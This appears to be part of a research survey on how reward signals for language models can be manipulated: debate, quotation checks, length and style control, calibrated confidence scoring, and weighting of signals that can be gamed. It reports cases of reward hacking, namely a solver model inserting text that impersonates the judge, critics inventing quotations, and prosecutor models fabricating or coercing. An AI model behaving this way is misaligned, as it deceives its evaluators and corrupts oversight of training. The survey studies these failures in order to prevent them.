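Developers can use debate to make interested parties compete, a remedy that Milgrom and Roberts considered for firms in 1986. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict is the reward. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

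In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. This is much like consultancy, since the solution argues for its own answer. In the debate version, the same model also wrote a critique of the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and the two roles received

solver's reward = share of votes accepting the answer; critic's reward = 1 − that share

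The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in either version's reward. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stayed about the same. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

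The two-point gain at the peak is modest. Accuracy then stayed near that peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

However, the opponent introduced influence of its own. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge much weaker, critics invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped in that case. Kenton and colleagues (2026) also mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who used an easier set of problems and found that accuracy rose but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

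Mathematics suits debate because the judge can see when a step has been skipped. Nobody has shown that having an opponent protects training equally well on personal advice, where a judge cannot work out the answer independently.

### Checking what an advocate claims

Fact-checks catch inventions, but an opponent can also point out what an advocate left out, which matters because omission is a common way to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues in which many errors under human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a consultant could do using only genuine quotations.

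Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations contributed by running their experiment with free argument only, with quotations only, and with both. Accuracy in both debate and consultancy was lowest with free argument alone, since an advocate could make up a different story, and highest with quotations alone. Removing the advocate's own words while keeping the evidence therefore weakened wrong advocates more than right ones. This works only where a trusted text exists, and even then some model judges believed quotations that the tool had marked as unverified.

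For the user with a sore back, a checker could confirm that the message mentions kidney disease and that a drug reference contains a warning against ibuprofen. Quoting both would support the answer that corrects the user. But the same reference also contains true sentences about how widely people use ibuprofen, and an answer that agreed with the user could quote those. The evaluator would still need somebody to point out the warning.

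A penalty for false claims acts on the advocate instead of the judge. Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their prosecutors. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable reduced misconduct at first, as did fine-tuning it on clean examples, but much of the improvement disappeared once training again rewarded belief change alone. Training the model to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them and left its behaviour nearly unchanged. The lasting reductions came from changing the reward:

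reward = increase in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of misconduct found

(A small bonus for correct formatting is left out.) A separate model looked for eleven kinds of misconduct, including fabrication, misrepresentation and coercion. After 200 steps, the number of kinds found per trial had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts, which most damages an evaluator's information.

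The penalized prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by about 26% to 49% during training, depending on the model and the examples, far less than when belief change was the only goal. The smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that jurors lost useful information, because belief based on invented evidence doesn't help an evaluator. The experiment can't distinguish a loss of useful information from a reduction in invented evidence, since it rewarded prosecutors for convincing jurors whether or not the evidence justified it and didn't measure whether jurors reached better verdicts.

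Like the penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, this penalty works only as well as its detector. The Old Bailey prosecutors worked from a short fixed list, so their inventions were fairly easy to find, but a checker of open-ended advice would have to search for sources. Relying on the person who scores the answer to catch inventions looks hopeless, because people in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

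### When to withhold the argument

It is better to withhold the arguments when the evaluator can settle the question without them. If a program can run the code or compare a number with an answer key, an explanation doesn't help judge correctness, and it gives the model something to exploit during training. A model judge that already gets 85% right may also become less accurate when it sees the arguments, as Sonnet 4 did, but the GPT-5.2 result shows that a developer should test this for each judge.

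Even a judge that makes mistakes can be more useful when it doesn't read the arguments. Flash Lite, the judge in the mathematics experiment, solved about two-thirds of the problems when it worked alone. Suppose it solved each problem itself and then compared only the final answers. On a problem that it gets right two times in three, a correct answer would match its own two times in three, and any particular wrong answer would match at most one time in three. Impersonation and confident prose could not change those odds. But on problems where the judge usually makes the same mistake, training would teach the model to make it too. The 2026 study did not test judging by final answers alone, so how it would compare with debate is unknown.

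Withholding the arguments also makes sense when the evaluator can see only one side, cannot check it, and its score will be used to train the advocate. Optimization then pushes R and F towards the same high value, and the evaluator does better relying on what it already knew. Withholding also makes sense when the judge is too weak to follow the dispute. Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell to chance accuracy after reading both sides.

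When the advocate has facts that the evaluator lacks, silencing the advocate loses a lot of information, and the story experiment indicates roughly how much. Showing the evaluator the source is best. If that isn't practical, a short critique from a capable opponent, with quotations the evaluator can verify, keeps much more of the information than silence does.

Advice raises a further difficulty because the user often needs the explanation too. If a user is about to take ibuprofen and the answer explains why that would be dangerous, an evaluator who sees only "take paracetamol" cannot reward the explanation. A developer could have one evaluator score the recommendation alone and another check the explanation for errors and omissions, so that a persuasive explanation could not raise the score of a bad recommendation.

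## Removing length, style and stated confidence from what is scored

An answer can also sway an evaluator through features that are not arguments, such as its length, bullet points or tone. Developers can remove the influence of such a feature by deleting it or by subtracting its estimated effect on the score. Subtraction seems to lose little information when applied to length and formatting, but it loses much more when applied to stated confidence.

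### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

AlpacaEval is a cheap test of chat models that was popular in 2023 and 2024. Each model answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares every answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. The judge tended to pick longer answers, so telling a model how long its answers should be could change its score substantially. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. It won 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

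Their correction is a regression, which splits the judge's verdicts into parts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting these terms to the verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to predict what the judge would have chosen had the answers been equally long.

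Suppose the model term is −0.8, the model's short answers contribute another −0.8, and the instruction term is zero. The raw win rate is then 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. If the answers were equal in length, it would be 1/(1 + e^0.8), or about 31%. Adjusting for length raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%.

The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each model gained when the researchers asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

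| Model | Win rate with ordinary answers, raw | Win rate with ordinary answers, length-controlled | Gain from verbosity, raw | Gain from verbosity, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0% | 50.0% | +41.4 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% | +13.8 | +12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 25.3% | +15.2 | +12.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 23.7% | +10.9 | +0.2 |

The control worked well for the baseline and for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by being verbose instead of concise, compared with 15 without the control. That remaining gain may be partly leftover bias and partly the value of the extra detail.

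Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with those from human votes in Chatbot Arena. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. At the time, nobody had adjusted the Arena rankings for length, so they still reflected voters' own preference for long answers, and the correction could easily have made the two rankings less alike. The closer match suggests that the judge had given length more weight than human voters did, and that the correction discarded little those voters cared about. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the improvement has a p-value of 0.07 and concerns the ranking of whole models, not the choice between two answers.

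### Style control on human votes

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, soon applied the same idea to the votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), it added length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages as features in the Bradley–Terry calculation behind the ranking. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers divided by their total, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalized the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

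Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of length advantage on this scale raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. When it controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

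Style control is still in use. In April 2026 Arena, the company that now runs the site, released its leaderboard history, which includes separate rankings with and without the adjustment for text, vision, search and documents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking has been unadjusted by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently in search. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases it had found in some of its votes. One favoured the answer on the left of the screen, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. An answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality, so correcting for it removes no information about quality.

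### When length and style carry information

The length variable in a regression shows that one answer is longer but not why. LMSYS concedes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the explanation, the length coefficient absorbs part of that reward, and the correction then subtracts it from every long answer.

Dubois and colleagues constructed an extreme case by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because it treated the losses as an effect of length and estimated that the model would do well at full length, even though shortening the answers had removed their content. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three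 times the raw rate.

Length also matters in itself when the user has asked for a particular length. A detailed comparison of two mortgages needs a much longer answer than a one-line definition, but a correction with one coefficient penalizes each extra paragraph equally in both. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is often undefined unless the user states it. In its experiments, changing only the length instructions still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. When the user has stated a length, a developer can check directly whether the answer meets it, without a correction.

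The same goes for tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the regression to emojis and the emotional tone of answers, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like the effect of flattery. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had written prompts like "Roast me", which ask for a sarcastic answer.

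In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which ranks models by the votes of people using a chat application, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they read the delay as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th. However, the reasoning versions of Claude models did better on difficult prompts than the versions without reasoning. If they also take longest on those prompts, adjusting for the delay may remove some of the benefit of reasoning. Scale AI acknowledges that the effects of style could have hidden causes of this kind.

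Those effects are all on rankings, but a poor correction can do more harm in training, because the model adapts to it. Suppose evaluators give an answer up to one extra point for length as it grows to 300 words, and nothing for words beyond that. A penalty of one point per 300 words exactly cancels this bonus at 300 words, but it takes two points from a 600-word answer that gained only one. Training would then discourage long answers even where they are needed.

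Some evidence of this appeared in 2025 and 2026, most of it indirect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who observed that existing methods of separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to poor performance afterwards. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits the shape of the length bias instead of assuming it is linear, and reports improvements on several benchmarks. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a method that regularizes the reward model against spurious features won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. That result compares two corrections, so it does not show that the penalty was worse than no correction.

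*One Bias After Another* has a narrower goal of ensuring that length alone never makes a wrong answer score above a right one. The paper tests reward models on school mathematics problems, using short and long versions of the same correct solution. Finding and removing the internal signal that tracked length closed the gaps in score between the versions without lowering the models' accuracy. After this correction, a reward model can still score a long answer highly for its content.

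Another way to avoid overcorrecting is to check answers for errors that style might hide. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking in which automated fact-checks count for 25% and human votes for the rest. It had checked more than 2 million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, so the votes had contained little information about errors. Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since good formatting helps the reader, but it worries about polished answers that conceal mistakes. It does not recommend ranking by fact-checks alone because, as its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) points out, the surest way for a model to avoid saying anything false is to make no claims.

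### Why confidence is different

An evaluator who cannot check an answer may give it credit for sounding sure. Deleting every expression of confidence before scoring would prevent this, but training could then no longer favour one level of stated confidence over another. For example, if two replies to a question about the capital of Australia were "Canberra, 99% sure" and "Canberra, 60% sure", the deletion would make them identical, so they would have to get the same score.

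A reward that ignores stated confidence can't reward calibration, so nothing in the training pushes a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it labels 70% are correct. Users need calibrated probabilities to decide when to look something up or ask a doctor.

Discounting confidence statistically preserves more information than deleting it, but only if the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a knowledgeable evaluator gives a firm answer three extra points when it is right and three fewer when it is wrong, and always adds two points for sounding sure. A regression can subtract the two points and keep the three-point adjustment. An evaluator who cannot check the answer adds only the two points, so after the subtraction the score contains no information about confidence.

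Removing a feature from what is scored loses little information if an evaluator who knows the content would learn little more about the answer's value from that feature. This is mostly true of length, because an evaluator who has read the answer has already seen what the extra words contain. The exceptions above are cases where the correction also removed some of the content's value, or where the user had asked for a particular length or tone. Removing stated confidence does lose information about value, even when the evaluator knows that "Canberra" is correct, because the reply with the better-founded confidence is more useful to the person who has to act on it.

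### Scoring the stated probability

Developers do not have to choose between rewarding a confident tone and ignoring it. They can ask the model for a probability p and compare it with the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. The Brier rule charges a penalty of (p − y)². If the model is in fact right with probability q, the expected penalty is

q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

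The second term is zero when the stated probability equals the true one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its expected penalty is 0.24 when its stated probability is 60%, about 0.39 when it is 99%, and 0.25 when it is 50%. Overstating and understating confidence therefore both increase the penalty. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest probability always has the best expected score.

Ordinary training on questions with an answer key lacks this property. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess carries no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training often makes calibration worse and increases the rate of incorrect answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that it will produce an overconfident model. If one option is right 60% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always choosing it, so training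 pushes the model's own probability for that option towards 100%.

The same paper describes a small change that corrects this. When the model picks an option to which it gave probability p, the reward is 1 − p if the option is right and −p if it is wrong. An option given 90% probability therefore gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, which averages to zero if such options are right nine times in ten. On average, training on this reward moves the model in the same direction as reducing the Brier penalty would.

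*Beyond Binary Rewards* deals with models that reason in writing and then state both an answer and a confidence. Its method, RLCR, uses

reward = y − (p − y)²

The first y is needed because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while an honest attempt with confidence q earns q² on average. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and about 0.21 if it states 99%. Since q² increases with q, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and state its probability honestly.

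The paper proves that this works for the Brier rule and for other scoring rules with bounded penalties. Without a bound, the deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. A logarithmic rule, for example, puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. On a question the model has an even chance of getting right, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 on average for correctness and lose 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, but its model states its confidence in an answer it has already given, so it cannot gain by choosing a worse one.

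According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, RLCR improved both accuracy and calibration, and the stated confidence was also useful afterwards for weighting answers when several were combined. *ConfTuner* (2025) extends the idea to fine-tuning, applying a version of the Brier rule to the probabilities a model gives to the possible confidence statements. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence expressed during the reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy. The proofs are firmer than the experiments because they describe the best possible model under each reward, and a real training run can stop well short of it.

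### The need for an outcome

All these methods need a way to check whether the answer was right. Mathematics problems and factual questions come with answer keys, and Arena's fact-checks suggest that some claims in open conversation could be scored too. A model that assigned 87% confidence to every claim there would match the average accuracy and have an expected penalty of 0.113, but its readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt. If it could identify 60 claims in every 100 that were 99% likely to be true, and assigned 99% to those and 69% to the rest, the expected penalty would fall to 0.092.

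Checking errors distort the probabilities a model learns to state. If a checker misjudges one answer in ten, a model that is right 90% of the time will have only 82% of its answers marked correct, so it scores best by stating 82%. The problem is worse when the outcome is an evaluator's opinion, because the scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting whether the evaluator will accept its answer. The Old Bailey prosecutors' juror ended up nearly certain of guilt in almost every case. A model trained as those prosecutors were could state 96% each time and be well calibrated to the juror while conveying nothing about the evidence.

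Where outcomes are available, a developer can hide the model's stated probability from the evaluator and still reward calibration. The evaluator judges the content, and a program compares the probability with the outcome. For the user with a sore back, the claim that ibuprofen is risky in kidney disease can be checked against a drug reference, so a model could learn to be firm about it. But nobody records whether paracetamol is enough for this user's pain, or the outcome of most personal advice.

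## How to choose the degree of insulation

A reward is usually a sum of several signals, so a developer who distrusts one of them can reduce its weight instead of removing it. Economists have studied how to set such a weight when the data change in response to it.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe a designer who wants a decision y to match a hidden quality η. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance. It sees only a statistic x about each site, and it uses the rule y = βx + β₀. Website owners know the rule and respond to it:

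x = η + m·β·γ

γ is an owner's gaming ability, and m measures how easy the statistic is to manipulate in general. The more weight the rule puts on x, the more each owner inflates it, and owners differ in how much they can inflate it.

A naive designer estimates the rule from data collected before anyone had a reason to cheat. In those data x equals η, so the naive weight is 1. Once the rule is in force, owners inflate x and the rule stops working well. The designer can refit it to the new data, but the owners will adjust again. This process may settle at a fixed point, where the weight that best fits the data is the one that was in force when the data were generated.

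Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer should go further and commit to a weight below the fixed point. In their numerical example, m and the variances of η and γ are all 1, and gaming ability is unrelated to quality. After β₀ has absorbed the average inflation, the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The naive weight gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. The fixed point is a weight of 0.68, which gives an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29. A regression on the data produced at that weight would give 0.74, so the designer has to keep the weight at 0.59 despite the regression result.

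A weight slightly below the fixed point works better than the fixed point itself. The fixed point already makes the best use of the data as they are, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost nothing in how well the rule uses them. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate, and that gain is roughly proportional to the cut.

This result assumes that the designer cares only about η. A school might also value the ability to prepare for a test, because that ability helps in later courses. In the same example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer cares about, the best weight is above the fixed point. An evaluator of advice is partly in this position, because a clearly argued answer is both more persuasive and more useful to the reader.

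A developer can commit to a weight more easily than a search engine operator can, because nobody outside the developer's company needs to believe the promise. The developer may have to resist the routine practice of collecting fresh judgments and refitting the reward model, which corrects for influence that has already appeared but at best leads to the fixed point.

### A small model of an evaluator

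The same reasoning shows how much a developer might lose by blinding an evaluator completely. Suppose the values v of different answers have mean 0 and variance 1. An insulated signal, such as a check against a rubric, measures the value with some noise:

z = v + e, where e has variance 1

An open signal, such as users' votes, is more precise but admits influence:

x = v + u + b·g, where u has variance 0.5

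Here b is the weight of the open signal in the reward, and g is an answer's success in exploiting that signal. Only differences in g matter, because the ranking of answers would not change if every answer gained equally from influence. The variance of g, s², measures these differences. All these quantities are independent and have mean 0.

The reward is a·z + b·x. Subtracting v gives its error:

(a + b − 1)·v + a·e + b·u + b²·g

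Since the four parts are independent, the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

(1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.5·b² + s²·b⁴

For any given b, the best a makes the derivative −2(1 − a − b) + 2a equal to zero, so a = (1 − b)/2. The first two terms are then (1 − b)²/4 each, and the total becomes

(1 − b)²/2 + b²/2 + s²·b⁴ = 0.5 − b + b² + s²·b⁴

The influence term grows with the fourth power of the weight b because a larger weight both attracts more influence and increases the effect of that influence. Doubling b multiplies the term by 16.

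Without influence, the error is lowest when −1 + 2b = 0, which gives a best weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. With s² at 4, the condition becomes −1 + 2b + 16b³ = 0, so the best weight is about 0.295. The open signal's total noise is now 0.5 + 4b², and the best predictor would give a signal with that much noise a weight of 1/(2 + 8b²). The fixed point is where this weight equals b, at about 0.34.

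| Choice when s² = 4 | Weight b | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Close the channel (blinding) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Keep the weight that was best without influence | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Refit until the weight is stable | 0.34 | 0.329 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.295 | 0.322 |

In this example, blinding and doing nothing produce the same error, and an intermediate weight removes over a third of it. Most of that gain comes from taking influence into account at all. Committing to a weight below the fixed point adds very little here, though Frankel and Kartik show that it can add much more when the lowest-quality agents are also the most eager to game the rule. In some such cases, the refitted rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is nearly perfect.

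A developer will not know s² precisely, and setting the weight too high increases the error more than setting it too low by the same amount. Roughly halving the best weight, to 0.15, gives an error of 0.37, while raising it by the same amount, to 0.44, gives 0.40. It therefore makes sense to start with a low weight and increase it while tests still show an improvement.

The value of the open signal also depends on what the evaluator already knows. If V is the error with the channel closed, the formula becomes

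V·(1 − b)² + 0.5·b² + s²·b⁴

In the example, V is 0.5. If the evaluator is well informed, with V at 0.1 and s² still at 4, the best weight is about 0.13, which lowers the error only from 0.100 to 0.085. Keeping the weight at 0.5 would raise the error to 0.40. This matches the pattern with Powell's closed door and fits the results of the debate experiments.

### Two attempts to tune a weight

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Meta varied the weight on user approval. Meta measured approval by the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. It trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on the Love reward, and each answered at least a million prompts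 from real users.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells are a clear case of influence. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Training therefore reinforced farewells along with warmth. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which hurts users whose first message left out something important.

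Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in reactions but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, so the middle setting looks like the better tradeoff, as Han and colleagues concluded. The b⁴ in the small model can't be confirmed from these results, because the trial tested only three settings, the gain at the middle one is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%), and helpfulness fell partly because training effort went to Love instead. But the trial shows that a developer can find a tolerable weight by trying several, without a theory of why users like a message.

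In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tuned many weights at once in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app guessed things such as income from how people used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily each could be faked. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of variability.

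The researchers then built a rule that accounts for these costs. Telling participants how a rule worked reduced accuracy by 23% on average for ordinary rules, but by only about 8% for the adjusted rule. In the researchers' simulations, repeated retraining could perform poorly and sometimes never settled, which also supports the warning about refitting.

Björkegren and colleagues criticize the common practice of allowing only predictors with a good theoretical justification, because it treats the included predictors as impossible to fake and the excluded ones as effortless to fake, while most behaviour lies in between. Using a fixed rubric relies on much the same assumption, and the padded medical answers showed how easily a model can satisfy a listed item. A developer could copy the Kenyan method with short training runs that each reward one feature, such as citations or stated confidence,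 and measure how much that feature increases without the answers getting better. People and training runs may respond differently, so the method would need to be tested on models.

### When to close the channel

In the small model, the slope of the error at b = 0 is −1, however large s² is. Putting a little weight on the open signal therefore always reduces the error, and closing the channel is right only if one of the model's assumptions fails.

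The developer may be unable to tune the weight. If the only choices are 0.5 and zero, the error with the channel open is 0.25 + s²/16, which exceeds 0.5 when s² is above 4. At a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 48. A developer can't simply tell a judge to give an argument a weight of 0.25, but can often get a similar effect by scoring each answer with and without the argument and taking a weighted average of the two scores. This requires more scoring, but it makes untunable channels fairly rare.

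Influence may also do harm beyond making scores less accurate. For instance, flattery can hurt the person who receives it, and a persuasive model might mislead its users as well as its evaluator. If this direct harm is at least b at every weight, it cancels the −b in the formula, and the total never falls below 0.5. A smaller harm can also be a reason to keep the channel closed if it is fixed and arises as soon as the channel opens. With s² at 4, opening the channel lowers the total by at most 0.178, so any fixed harm above that is enough. Harm that grows only with the square of the weight is a reason to lower the weight, but not to set it to zero.

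The remaining case is that worse answers exert more influence. Suppose each answer's influence includes a term −k·v, whatever weight the developer chooses, so that poor answers gain and good ones lose. The open signal then contains (1 − k)·v, which no longer rises with value once k reaches 1. This justifies closing the channel only if the influence persists at low weights, because if it shrinks along with the weight, a small enough weight makes the signal informative again. Persistent influence could come from habits a model learned in pretraining, or from an advocate trained elsewhere to persuade.

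Users' own false beliefs also persist at any weight, but users express them whatever the developer does. Their effect on an evaluator is therefore partly ordinary noise, which the best predictor already discounts. The extra cut that Frankel and Kartik recommend applies to the model's growing tendency, as training proceeds, to write answers that exploit those beliefs.

The model leaves out rare and severe harm. Under squared error, one terrible answer is equivalent to some number of mediocre ones, but a developer may weigh them differently. If opening the channel otherwise reduces the average loss by 0.178 but causes a disaster once in 1,000 answers, a loss of 178 units per disaster cancels the benefit. The risk of disaster doesn't always favour insulation, because hiding a user's illness can also cause one. For high-stakes questions, a developer should compare the worst outcomes with and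 without the channel as well as the averages.

It also assumes that influence grows smoothly with the weight and that s² stays the same during training. Longer training gives a model more chances to find an exploit, and it can find one suddenly, so a weight that was safe in a short run may be too high in a long one.

### The seven cases side by side

The table sets out what insulation removed, or would remove, in each of the cases.

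| Case | What insulation removes | Information lost | Influence that comes in without it | Is there a selective remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approval and GPT-4o | Users' votes | Whether the answer worked, and what tone people like | Reward for agreeing with mistaken users | Partly. Reweighting by the validity of the claim is promising but untested in training |
| Consistency training | The effect of a user's suggestion on the answer | Correct suggestions, and sometimes evidence | Wrong suggestions | Often for evidence, through balanced training. Much less for bare guesses |
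| Advice scored without a profile | Facts about the person asking | Illnesses, operations, debts | Bias about identity or hardship, and irrelevant detail | Plausible. Showing only relevant facts is untested in training |
| One reward model for everyone | Who made each choice | Tastes and needs that differ between people | A user's own liking for agreement | Partly. Withheld opinions can leak back through other facts |
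| Fixed rubrics | Overall judgment | Qualities the list omits | Length, tone and general impression | Promising. Judges can compare answers on listed criteria |
| Judging without arguments | The case for an answer | Facts the judge can't get elsewhere | Invention and selective quotation | Yes, where an opponent can quote a source the judge trusts |
| Length, style and confidence | Features of the wording | Little for length, much for confidence | Credit for long or assured answers | Yes for length. For confidence, only where someone records the outcome |

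Removing information does the least harm when the evaluator can get it elsewhere. A judge who has never seen the story, or the user's surgical history, cannot recover what was removed.

The better-tested selective remedies rely on something outside the evaluator, such as an answer key, a source text or a recorded outcome. That explains why the evidence is strongest for mathematics and reading questions and weakest for personal advice. It also suggests that a developer with money to spend may gain more by building such checks than by refining the insulation.

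In most rows, useful and misleading material appear together, often in the same sentence or vote, so a developer has to divide the input more finely before deciding what to do with it.

### Sorting the message

It helps to sort text from a user into facts, tastes, claims and pressure. Facts are details of the user's situation that the user is well placed to know. Tastes are preferences between acceptable answers. Claims are statements about the world that someone else could check. Pressure is anything that pushes for agreement without adding a reason.

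The message about the sore back contains all of these:

| Part of the message | Kind | What the evaluator should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have kidney disease" | Fact | Use it in full, as the answering model does |
| "I dislike strong drugs" | Taste | Use it to choose between safe answers |
| "ibuprofen is safe for me" | Claim | Read it together with the result of a check |
| "I'm sure" | Pressure | Give it no weight as evidence about ibuprofen |

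The claim stays visible because it makes an explicit warning more valuable, but the evaluator needs to know that the claim is false. The certainty is likewise not evidence about ibuprofen, though it could be a reason to state the correction more plainly.

A language model can do some of this sorting. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used one this way to build their health profiles. They stress that this step must capture the information faithfully and completely, so a developer who adapts it should also keep dates and recent events. A developer could decide which facts an evaluator needs by asking professionals to rank them, as Kempermann and colleagues did.

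### Testing in matched pairs

The next step is to test the evaluator with misleading and useful additions to the same message. Suppose it scores answers from 0 to 10. The table gives invented score gaps between the answer that recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen, and the answer that approves ibuprofen.

| Addition to the user's message | No shield | Everything about ibuprofen hidden | Claims checked and labelled |
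|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "I'm sure ibuprofen is safe for me" | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| "My kidney specialist saw this week's tests and approved two days of ibuprofen" | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Without a shield, the false claim moves the gap by 4 points and the specialist's approval moves it by 5. Hiding everything about ibuprofen removes both effects. Checking the claims reduces the misleading effect by 3.5 points and the useful one by only 1.

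A developer can judge such results by the limit Gupta and colleagues used, which allows useful input to lose at most half as much influence as misleading input. They also required the influence of misleading cues to fall by at least 5 percentage points. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but fixing them before the test keeps a developer from calling just any improvement a success.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on two-option questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose" one of the options. The claim was right half the time, so it carried no information. The reward included a bonus for answering correctly against a wrong claim, but none for agreeing with a right one. Under this reward, the best policy is to ignore the claim.

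On the validation questions, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71% to 78% when the claim was right, from 63% to 69% when it was wrong, and from 66% to 81% when there was no claim. The trained model was therefore slightly less accurate with a correct claim than with none. Because it had become better at the questions overall, the gains on questions with claims hid its failure to use the correct ones. The method suits cues that are worthless, but real users are often right more than half the time about their own affairs. Training and test messages should therefore contain roughly the mix of good and bad input that the model will receive in use.

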